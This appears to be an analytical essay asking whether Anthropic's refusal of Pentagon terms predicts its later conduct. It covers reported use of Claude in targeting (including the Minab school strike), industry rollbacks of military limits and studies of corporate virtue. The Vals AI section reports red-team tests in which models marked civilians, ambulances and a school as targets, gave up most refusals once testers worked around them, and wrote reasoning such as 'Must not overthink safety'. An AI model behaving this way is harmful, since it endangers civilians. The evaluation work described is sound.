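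Which column is closer to the truth depends on how much Anthropic's leaders expected to lose by refusing. If they believed Hegseth's broadest threat, few ordinary companies would have taken the same risk, so the ratio is nearer to 4. If they thought he was bluffing and expected applause, it is nearer to 1.5. The estimate based on competitors' answers gave a similar range, from 2 to 4, but multiplying the two estimates would count the same refusal twice. The ratio also doesn't distinguish conviction from other strong motives. If a company that wanted control would also refuse with probability 0.6, the ratio between that explanation and conviction is exactly 1.

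### Refusals that nobody hears about

The calculation assumes that a company's refusal becomes public whatever kind of company it is. In practice, the public hears about only some refusals, and the company often decides which ones.

If 100 principled companies and 100 ordinary ones all receive the same demand, then at the rates above, 60 principled and 15 ordinary companies refuse. If every refusal is public, 60 out of 75, or 80 percent, come from principled companies. But an ordinary company that refuses for the sake of its reputation will always announce it, since a secret refusal would bring no benefit. If only a third of the principled refusers go public, and the rest decline quietly to avoid embarrassing a customer, the public sees 20 principled refusals and 15 ordinary ones, and the principled share falls to 57 percent. The share could also rise above 80 percent if principled companies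 like to explain themselves in public and ordinary ones stay quiet for fear of retaliation.

Hidden refusals also distort how people see Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI says it rejected the Pentagon's wording about models with "minimal refusal rates", and the public learned about this only because The Intercept sued for the documents. Google apparently dropped out of a drone contest after an ethics review but didn't present its withdrawal as a matter of principle. Neither company got much credit, and there may be other refusals that no lawsuit or former employee has revealed.

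Concessions can stay hidden in the same way. Anthropic's agreement to give up most of its restrictions became widely known through the litigation. If the Pentagon had accepted the last two limits, the public might not have learned about either the concessions or the refusal. Anthropic did not fully control the publicity, because unnamed insiders had described the negotiations to reporters in January, before Amodei made his statement. That makes it a little less likely that the company staged the conflict.

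*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on how AI companies show good intentions, identifies two problems that bear on future cases. The first is how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. Military contracts are mostly secret, so a company can announce a red line and sign a contract that barely includes it. The second is how a signal's meaning shifts as incentives change. Other companies have watched Anthropic defy the Pentagon and, within nine months, make the largest stock market debut in history. If they conclude that they can defy the Pentagon without serious harm to their business, more of them will try it, and the next refusal will be weaker evidence than this one.

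## Check the stance against deployments and model behaviour

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026. Two days later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the US military reportedly used Claude to help choose what to bomb. This was consistent with Anthropic's position, since the company had refused only fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. But anyone who credits a company for refusing one military use should also check what it supplies for other military uses, and how its models respond to requests that its rules forbid.

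### The best evidence is missing where it matters most

Companies can fake some kinds of evidence about their conduct much more easily than others. Any company can issue a statement. A contract term is harder to fake because the customer has to agree to it, and a technical safeguard is harder still because someone has to build and run it. Tests by outsiders are usually better evidence than either, since the tester picks the requests. A record of enforcement is probably the hardest to fake, because blocking or dropping a customer for breaking the company's rules usually costs it revenue, and the customer can contradict a false account.

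| Evidence | How a company could make it look better than it is | What it can show | What outsiders see of it on classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Choose words that sound broader than the commitment | The position a company will defend in public | The same statement |
| Contract term | Publish only the favorable clauses | What the customer agreed to | Excerpts and redacted pages |
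| Technical safeguard | Describe a filter without saying what it misses | What the company is able to block | The company's own description |
| Tested behavior | Train the model to do well on known tests | How a model responds to the tester's requests | Nothing, because testers only have the commercial models |
| Enforcement record | Publicize the easy cases and stay quiet about the hard ones | Whether the company applies its rules at its own expense | Whatever the company, the customer or a leaker reveals |

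Evidence that is hard to fake can still come from a different product than the one the military uses. Anyone with an account can test a commercial model, but outsiders cannot test the versions on classified networks. The developer may not see much more than outsiders do. Anthropic, for example, could not read the Pentagon's prompts on Claude Gov. If a company has no record of enforcing its rules on these networks, the customer may have followed them, or the company may have had no way of detecting violations.

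Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that the red lines AI companies promote set "a remarkably low bar". The red lines concern extreme cases, while militaries already use AI to support targeting without any transparent testing. This criticism applies to every company that has published a red line, including those that signed the Pentagon's terms. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey is a scholar of international law.

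### What companies with red lines still supply

The July 2025 contracts brought all four developers close to military targeting work. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reported that their models would run on platforms including Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI in conflict at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

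Under the contracts, the companies were also due to forecast the dangers of their own products, on the grounds that frontier developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Biddle reported that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called that claim dubious. If Khlaaf is right, the Pentagon is relying on its suppliers for warnings they may not be able to give.

Anthropic has the best-known red lines of any AI developer, but for a time its model was also the most involved in actual fighting. According to Computer Weekly, the US military used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude was more involved than its competitors partly because Anthropic reached the classified networks first. DW reported in May that ChatGPT and other AI products would replace Claude on those networks, so other developers may soon have similar records.

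### Claude, Maven and the war in Iran

The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post reported that the military used Claude to analyze intelligence and identify targets in Iran, as the journalist Karen Hao recounted on Science Friday. The Post put the number at around 1,000. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that the Pentagon struck around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Maven, which ran Claude. Military sources told the Post that AI was turning "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".

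These reports don't make clear whether Claude proposed targets itself or summarized files about targets that analysts or other software had already found. The difference matters less than it seems, because a summary can also lead an officer to approve a strike. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that when humans decide which targets to bomb, they provide the kind of supervision campaigners want to require. But he added that the military still comes to rely on AI to choose the targets, and that how thoroughly anyone vets them is a separate question.

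The pace of a thousand strikes in a day doesn't by itself show that humans were approving lists without reading them. If 50 officers each reviewed 20 targets in a ten-hour shift, every target would get half an hour, and planners had probably prepared many of them before the war. But Israel's campaign in Gaza shows that humans can approve targets with almost no review. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*, people there approved AI-selected targets in seconds, and sometimes checked only that the target was male.

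### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing mostly children. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iran put the number at 168 or more.

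President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, investigations by several news organizations, including the BBC and The New York Times, concluded that US forces had most likely carried it out. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that the US military still had not officially accepted responsibility.

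There is wider agreement that outdated information was one cause. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence record of it. The role of AI is much more contested. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. According to this summary, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. The headline goes further than the findings, since AI was only one of four causes.

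Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India reported that Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then.

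Even if Maven recommended the school, Claude may have had nothing to do with it. Maven also contains image-recognition algorithms that make many mistakes on their own. In 2024, they correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent of the time in snow, according to the Brennan Center. The error could also have come from an old database entry. If the entry listed the building as part of the base, even software that worked perfectly would have returned it as a target. But Claude might have repeated the entry in a fluent summary that gave an officer no reason to check it. Anthropic can't establish alone whether Claude contributed, though publishing the Pentagon's inquiry might settle the question.

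US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures. It also responded to the strike by expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, although investigators partly blamed AI for the strike. That could be sensible, because software can compare an old record with a recent image much faster than an analyst can, but it would also make the military depend more on the models' judgment.

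### What Amodei said about the strike

In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei called the Minab strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the military's use of Anthropic's models had not violated the company's policies. "I don't know what role Claude or any other AI had," he said, adding that Anthropic can't see how the military used its models. He thought the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been followed.

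The admission of ignorance is believable because it matches what Lin found about Claude Gov, but it undermines the reassurance. If Anthropic can't see how the military used Claude, it also can't check whether a human made a real decision, so Amodei had to rely on what others said or on how the military normally works. Amodei may well be right, as Petraeus thinks, but his own belief is weak evidence that anyone enforced the red line in this war.

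The strike also shows how little the red line covers, since it lets software compile the list a person chooses from. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses Minab to examine how decision-support systems shift mental work in military decisions away from people. Tech Policy Press points out that neither Anthropic's court filings nor the Pentagon's mention the civilians killed in Iran. The two sides argued about uses the Pentagon said it didn't want yet, while the use they both accepted was already contributing to strikes.

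Anthropic's main argument against fully autonomous weapons makes this harder to defend. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, it will also put some wrong ones on a list. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher, argued that such models should not be used anywhere they could get people killed. "You're going to kill noncombatants," she said. The reply from Anthropic's position is that a human can catch the errors, so the disagreement is over how often a hurried reviewer does. If Bloomberg's account is right, the reviewers at Minab did not, though one case doesn't show how many other errors they caught.

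### The Vals AI tests

Outsiders can't test the military's models, so the nearest substitute is to test the commercial ones. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI, did this in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published on November 17, 2026. It tested 14 models from eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, in three settings. It asked the models for the targeting information that a weapon or its operator would act on, rather than for decisions on strikes, which models typically refuse to make.

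**Drone images.** Vals built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, armored vehicles, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. It took pictures from almost 200 camera positions, made the pictures look like real drone footage, and asked AI models to mark the military targets. Terrill (2026) reported in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half of the models did so when first asked. Wilkins (2026) reported in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71 percent of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 6 percent.

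These percentages measure how readily a model helped, not how often it picked out civilians, because they include any marked target, even a tank that a soldier could lawfully attack. But Vals also found that models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

Vals also used real combat footage. *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the study, reports that Opus 5.5 kept marking a soldier almost to the last frame as an attack drone closed in, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at first refused.

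In the second setting, a battlefield survey, a model watched a simulated reconnaissance flight and reported whether it could see people. If it reported people, a simulated strike followed, then a picture of the dead and wounded. Vals wanted to know whether models would notice the connection and stop, but most continued. In one run, GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations, although 20 of its reports led to a picture of the aftermath. The written reasoning of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, included the phrase "Must not overthink safety". DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted a scene with casualties and added, "that's fine, just report".

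Claude Opus 5.5 did better here, but it was slow to refuse. In one sequence it stopped cooperating only after eight strikes, whose victims included children, people in press or aid workers' vests, and a surrendering soldier. In one scenario it eventually refused to continue in about 90 percent of sequences.

For the third setting, Vals used real satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, before the strike. By then, a fence had separated the school from the military complex for several years, and the more detailed images showed a playground with children. The models had to mark and prioritize targets. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) gives the results for four of the models, with 32 trials in each condition.

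| Model | Developer | Marked the school when simply asked | Marked it after Vals worked around refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0% | 34% |

As the last column suggests, Vals easily overcame most refusals in all three settings. In the drone images, GPT-6 Astra marked a target in 92 percent of trials, up from 6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 82 percent, up from 36 percent. In one scenario of the battlefield survey, the share of sequences in which Opus 5.5 stopped fell from about 90 percent to 20 percent. No classifier blocked a request, so the models' trained refusals were the only obstacle.

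### Red lines did not predict the results

Anthropic's models did worst overall, according to 24 Канал's *Это доступно каждому* (2026), which retells a TechCrunch article. The gap on the school is too large to be chance. With 32 trials, a result of 69 percent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 51 to 82 percent, and a result of zero with a true rate of up to about 11 percent. The difference between 69 and 72 percent is only one trial, too few to be meaningful. But all the trials concern the same school, so we can't infer from them how often Opus 5.5 would mark schools in general.

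A model can score zero on the school either by refusing to look at the image or by studying it and recognizing the playground. OpenAI's zeros probably came at least partly from refusals, because the same three models marked the school in 28 to 41 percent of trials once Vals had worked around the refusals. Opus 5.5 still marked it about twice as often as they did. Its poor result therefore seems to reflect worse judgment about the image as well as more willingness to answer, unless OpenAI's models were still refusing some of the time.

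It would help to count civilian targets separately from dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), an earlier benchmark, compared how often language models chose each type in a simulated crisis. Measures like these are better evidence of a model's judgment than the share of trials in which it marked any target.

Nothing in these results suggests that a company's red lines make its models safer, though eight developers are too few for a firm conclusion. If red lines had that effect, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models should have behaved alike, and better than the others. Both companies publish a red line on autonomous weapons, yet their models were at opposite ends in the drone images. In the battlefield survey, GPT-6 Astra went on after casualties, as did the models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, two companies not known for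 a public stand like Anthropic's. Opus 5.5 was worse than OpenAI's models on the school but often stopped in the survey.

The best evidence for this comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Antipov reports that Claude Opus 4.6 marked the school in only 6 percent of trials, while the newer Opus 5.5 marked it in 69 percent. Anthropic's stance on autonomous weapons was the same when it released both models. The difference probably came from their training or capabilities, and the company's public stance neither prevented nor revealed it.

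The results support Anthropic's stated reason for refusing. A model that marks ambulances and a school as military targets is not reliable enough to run a weapon by itself, as Amodei had said nine months earlier. The same results suggest that such a model is also unsafe for drawing up target lists unless someone carefully checks each entry.

### What the tests leave open

Vals did not measure how accurately the models would find targets in a working weapons system, whether their answers complied with the law of armed conflict, or how they would perform in real US military work. Most of the drone scenes were artificial. Vals also considered general-purpose models impractical for guiding weapons in real time because they respond too slowly and drones have too little computing power. The Pentagon does not yet use frontier models directly in autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional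 Research Service, as cited by 24 Канал.

Vals was more worried about a less direct use, in which someone could have a model label large amounts of battlefield footage and then use the labels to train a program small enough to fit on a drone. OpenAI argues that a model confined to the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon. In this case the model would stay in the cloud, but the drone's program would still have learned what to attack from the model's labels.

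The bigger limitation is that Vals tested commercial models. Military versions probably refuse less, since the customer wants help with lawful targeting, and one disputed contract document includes a request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". It is not known whether they also judge images better. A developer could train a military version on the relevant imagery and test it more thoroughly, or it could only remove some refusals. The refusal rates Vals found are therefore a poor guide to what an officer on a classified network would see. If the military versions share most of their training with the commercial ones, they are more likely to share the errors of judgment than the refusal rates. The test also can't show what Claude did at Minab, because Opus 5.5 came later and nobody has said publicly which version Maven was running in February.

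In effect, Vals tested whether companies enforce their rules on the general public. Anthropic acknowledged that the results were unacceptable, and a spokesperson, Eduardo Maia Silva, told TechCrunch that the examples clearly violated its rules. He said the company's teams had been working on further safeguards before the study came out. OpenAI said it suspends accounts that break its rules and is developing more protections against misuse involving drones. It isn't clear whether either company's new safeguards will apply to military customers.

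### Anthropic's own warning

Two months before the Vals study, Anthropic had published tests with similar findings. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 10, 2026) covered finding people from scraps of information and writing software for weapons, two kinds of work that used to need scarce experts.

The tests on finding people are relevant to Anthropic's other red line, mass surveillance. In one test, its best model located ordinary photographs with a median error of 37 kilometers, compared with 151 kilometers for top players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognizing places, on a similar but not identical task. In another, models read a week of anonymous social media posts and tried to work out where each writer lived. At least one model came within a kilometer for 8 percent of the 1,697 people, though Anthropic attributed about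 a sixth of those hits to luck. A third test asked models to match accounts belonging to the same person. One model took about 11 minutes to analyze a body of text that would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Anthropic invented the accounts for that test, so it is weaker evidence about real investigations. Still, these results make Amodei's worry about surveillance more concrete, because models are reducing the human labor that once limited it.

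Claude models wrote flight software for simulated attack drones. The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a clearly visible parked vehicle in 80 percent of attempts. Its hit rate across all conditions was 20 percent, and no model succeeded consistently in the hardest conditions. The simulation was much simpler than a battlefield, but the models worked without human help or the internet, and Anthropic thinks the results are closer to a minimum than a maximum for what the models can do.

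Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing evidence that its own product can help people build weapons, which few companies do. The publication also served its interests. Anthropic used it to argue for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips and to warn that Chinese models anyone can download were not far behind, and both points support policies that would hurt some of its competitors. The figures may still be right, but Anthropic chose what to test and what to conclude.

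Anthropic also reported that, after finding people misusing Claude for weapons development, it had introduced new classifiers to detect and block such requests. It admitted that these would be imperfect, because much of the underlying engineering also has peaceful uses. But in its November study, Vals reported that no classifier had blocked any of its requests. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had aimed its classifiers at people designing weapons, while Vals was asking models to mark targets. If so, the safeguard existed but did not cover marking targets, which Anthropic's rules also forbid, and outsiders learned of the gap only because Vals tested the models.

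### What companies do about a breach

In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had found an adversary linked to Iran using Claude to try to target US naval forces (CBS News, *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, 2026). The disclosure shows that the company monitors its commercial service and will publish embarrassing findings. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would enforce its rules against a valuable customer, because any American company would want to stop such an attacker and would lose almost nothing by doing so.

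A case from September 2025 is more informative in that respect. Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a large scale. The customer was part of a close US ally's armed forces, so Microsoft risked losing both money and political goodwill. It acted under its ordinary terms of service and, unlike Anthropic, was not known for setting red lines. But it acted only after journalists exposed the practice, so its own checks had either missed the problem or not led to action.

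No frontier AI company is publicly known to have cut off the Pentagon for breaking its terms. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer in a dispute over which uses it would permit in future. If the Pentagon broke a company's terms on a classified network, the company would probably find out only from a whistleblower, who could go to prison for the disclosure.

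## Whether a refusal predicts later conduct and conduct elsewhere

If Anthropic's refusal is a sign of character, we would expect the company to keep its two limits in the years ahead and to behave better than its competitors in matters unrelated to weapons. AI companies have been making promises about military work since 2014, long enough to show what usually happens to them.

### Google's promise lasted less than seven years

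Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said that the terms on which he and his co-founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014 ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner treats this as the company's founding promise.

In 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind today's Maven Smart System, and used AI to detect and track objects in drone footage. The contract was worth less than $10 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine AI companies and describes their military records. But staff saw it as a way to win larger contracts. Between 3,100 and 4,600 employees, depending on the count, signed a letter asking Google to leave the project, and at least a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire in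 March 2019. It also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying the work might conflict with its AI principles.

Google had published those principles in 2018. They ruled out weapons meant to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms, but not military customers. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a joint $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government and military with cloud and AI services. Google later dismissed more than 50 employees after protests against the deal. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. So Google had been back in military work for years when it removed the bans on weapons and surveillance on February 4, 2025.

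Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI for national security. He later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles." Turner replies that both statements can't be true. Hassabis may have meant that Google would still weigh harms against benefits, as it always had. But Google had removed the bans, which were the part of its principles that outsiders could check.

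Google now says it supports a consensus against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and since April 2026 it has sold Gemini to the Pentagon for any lawful purpose. Employees could not stop this deal, although a staff revolt had ended Google's work on Maven. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened workers' position, and a current DeepMind researcher said automation was weakening it further. Google could also point out in 2026 that its competitors had already signed.

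### The other companies loosened their rules too

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted the phrase without announcing the change, but kept a separate ban on using its tools to develop or use weapons. By December it had partnered with Anduril, a weapons company, to help defend US and allied forces against drones. Few people reading the policy in January would have expected this partnership, though one can argue that shooting down drones is compatible with the ban on weapons. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI went from prohibition to "active embrace" in roughly a year.

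Anthropic also loosened its restrictions. In June 2024 it announced exceptions to its general usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but left the ban on designing or using weapons in place. A year later it launched Claude Gov, which refuses less often when given classified material. After the Pentagon's demand in the fall of 2025 it gave up every remaining restriction except the two it is now known for.

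| Company | Earlier rule | What the company did later |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No weapons meant to injure people; no surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | Removed both bans in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | Deleted the phrase in January 2024 |
| Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | Exempted US agencies, their contractors and close allies in November 2024, and more allies in September 2025 |
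| Anthropic | No designing or using weapons, among other limits | Made exceptions for selected agencies from June 2024; later kept only two limits for the Pentagon |
| xAI | None known | Has sought military work since 2025 |

Every company in the table that once had a broad rule has loosened it. Anthropic stands out for its two remaining limits, but it is too early to say that it will keep them. It has defended them for little more than a year, while Google kept its ban on weapons for more than six years before dropping it.

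### What the signatories of the 2018 pledge did

Companies can change their rules when their leaders or markets change, but a personal pledge should be harder to drop. Hassabis and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, were among the senior staff who signed a Future of Life Institute pledge in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" any work on lethal autonomous weapons, from development to sale or use.

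Under pressure in 2026, they did less than Turner thought the pledge required. Dean did the most in public, by writing against such weapons on social media and signing the court brief that supported Anthropic. Turner wanted him to threaten to resign if Google signed the contract. Hassabis passed Turner's proposed contract terms to policy staff and stayed in his job. Turner thought a signatory in this position could honestly explain how staying fits the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit.

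In the signatories' defense, nobody has shown that the Pentagon uses Gemini in an autonomous weapon, so Dean and Hassabis could argue that selling the Pentagon a general-purpose model does not yet "support" one. They could also argue that they do more good inside the company. Hassabis told his biographer that he wanted a seat at the table so he could help decide safety questions. But if such influence worked, Google's terms should have been at least as strict as OpenAI's. They were looser, though Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

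Turner also criticizes people outside Google. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had recently signed a call for red lines that named lethal autonomous weapons as an example, but they stayed publicly silent during the dispute. Stuart Russell, who has campaigned against such weapons for over a decade, agreed on stage to push the association he leads for a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion. According to Turner, the statement never appeared. The three researchers may have acted privately, and they had no contract to refuse. Still, if even committed campaigners avoided a quarrel with the US government, signing a pledge is poor evidence that someone will keep it when doing so could hurt them.

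### Why some limits held and others fell

How much a company stood to lose by keeping a limit explains most of this history. In 2018, staying out of weapons work meant giving up a small contract and a place in a bidding contest Google might have lost, while defying thousands of its engineers could have hurt it more. By 2025, military cloud contracts were worth billions, OpenAI and Meta had relaxed their own rules, and Google's staff had less leverage. OpenAI's and Meta's bans were so broad that keeping them meant giving up nearly the whole military market. Anthropic gave up almost nothing by keeping its two limits until the Pentagon objected to them.

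Where a company had written down its limit also mattered. Google, OpenAI and Meta could edit their published policies whenever they liked. Anthropic's limits were part of its terms with a customer, and it could not drop them quietly once the press was following the negotiations.

Selection also matters, because Anthropic had already given up the limits it was willing to give up, so the remaining ones were bound to look firm. But selection and the price of refusing don't fully explain Anthropic's conduct, because it kept its two limits after they had become expensive. No other company in the table is known to have done that with a military limit on this scale.

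Anthropic did not hold as firmly to another of its promises. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities in new models, committed it to halt development if its safeguards fell behind. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reviewed 12 companies' safety policies and found that eight had conditions for halting development, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. By early June 2026, all four of these companies had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic went from committing to a pause to considering one, depending on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

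Within about six months, Anthropic defied the Pentagon over two limits and gave up a promise that many safety researchers considered more important. Pausing alone could have cost it far more than the Pentagon's business, since a frontier company that stops for several months may lose its customers to competitors. The usual defense of dropping the promise is that one company's pause achieves little if the others carry on. That may be right, but the same reasoning would have justified signing the Pentagon's terms, because OpenAI was ready to take the work. Anthropic could answer that it would share responsibility for a forbidden use that it supplied, whereas the danger from AI development depends on what the whole industry does. Even so, anyone who predicted from the refusal that Anthropic would keep its other costly promises would have been wrong about this one.

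### Public virtue in other industries

Researchers have studied much larger groups of companies to see whether those that take a public stand behave better in general. Much of this work concerns the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. In August 2019 it published a statement in which 181 executives committed their companies to serving employees, communities and other groups as well as shareholders.

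In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) checked this commitment against records of federal penalties above $5,000. They compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other companies in 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the statement. Signatories are unusually large, so to make the comparison fair, they gave more weight to the other companies that most resembled signatories, until the two groups matched on size, profitability, growth and several other characteristics.

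A signatory was 21.2 percentage points more likely than a comparable company to have broken a federal rule in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for labor violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. Companies in the weighted sample had at least one violation in 54.3 percent of the years, so the overall gap implies rates of roughly 65 percent for signatories and 44 percent for the others. Signatories did not improve relative to the others after signing.

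These figures have limits. One year is a short time to reform a large company, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, although the results were similar when the study used two years on each side. The fines are a poor guide to how serious the violations were. The median workplace safety fine was below $10,000, but federal law keeps such fines low, and the researchers think the real damage was probably much greater. Regulators may also inspect prominent companies more often, and matching on size may not fully correct for that.

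Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favorable conclusion about the same statement. They argue that signing is a credible signal because executives who sign and then behave badly risk public shaming, and insincere signatories run a greater risk. They found that signatories were slightly more likely than other companies to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A commercial ratings agency also gave signatories higher environmental and social scores than other companies.

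Both sets of findings can be true. Leaving Russia was a public act that reporters and campaigners were tracking, while most fines for unsafe workplaces never make the news. Raghunandan and Rajgopal had earlier found that agency scores rise with how much a company discloses and are unrelated to its record of violations. Together, the studies suggest that a public stand best predicts good conduct in matters the public follows.

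Some companies may even do good because they have done harm. Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, tested this on 2,914 American companies from 1991 to 2005. They used a database that records about 80 good and bad points for each company, such as generous giving or hazardous waste, and totalled each kind separately. They compared each company with itself over time and found that when its bad points rose by one standard deviation, its good points rose the next year by 0.102 standard deviations on average. The effect was stronger in industries such as cars and aerospace (0.177). Companies with new problems in how they were run tended to do more good elsewhere instead of fixing those problems.

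An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation is real but too small to justify suspecting a particular company of hidden harm because it does something admirable. The database's good points are also less reliable measures than its bad points. Kotchen and Moon acknowledge that earlier researchers had found that the environmental good points did not predict a company's environmental performance. The database counts military work as a controversial business, along with tobacco, alcohol, gambling, firearms and nuclear power, and Kotchen and Moon found no clear sign that companies compensated for involvement in these businesses with good works.

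Such offsetting may be due to what psychologists call moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to misbehave afterwards. To test this, the economists List and Momeni created a firm and hired more than 1,500 workers, as they describe in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. When they told workers about the firm's charitable activities, 24 percent more of them shirked their main duties. In a further experiment, summarized by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, cheating rose by 25 percent when they redirected 5 percent of workers' wages to charitable activities, and by 53 percent when they redirected 29 percent. Those workers also earned less, so some may have cheated because they felt underpaid.

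At an AI company, moral licensing would mean that employees who are proud of a refusal cut corners on other work, such as testing a new model. That is possible, but the experiments involved workers on short jobs who cheated their own employer, which is very different from senior engineers endangering the public. The Roundtable results are not closely comparable either, because signing that statement had no immediate downside for a company, whereas Anthropic refused under threat. These studies are mainly a reason not to assume that a company that behaves well in one visible matter does so everywhere.

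### Does the company that refused also score higher elsewhere?

The most detailed ratings of AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute, whose summer 2026 index graded nine of them on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. These are the results for the five American companies.

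| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

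Anthropic came first, as it had in the previous edition, which came out in winter 2025, before its quarrel with the Pentagon became public. Its lead over OpenAI was modest, and its score of 2.66 is only a C+. The reviewers thought even the best companies had no adequate plan for controlling much more powerful AI. Several described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself.

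The index isn't a fully separate test, because the institute added military use as an indicator in this edition, under current harms. Reviewers praised Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance but criticized its "questionable military engagements", including the reported link to the Minab strike. The institute recommended stronger safeguards on military use. The companies stay in the same order if the whole area of current harms is left out. Converting the remaining letter grades to numbers then gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 1.9 and xAI 0.5.

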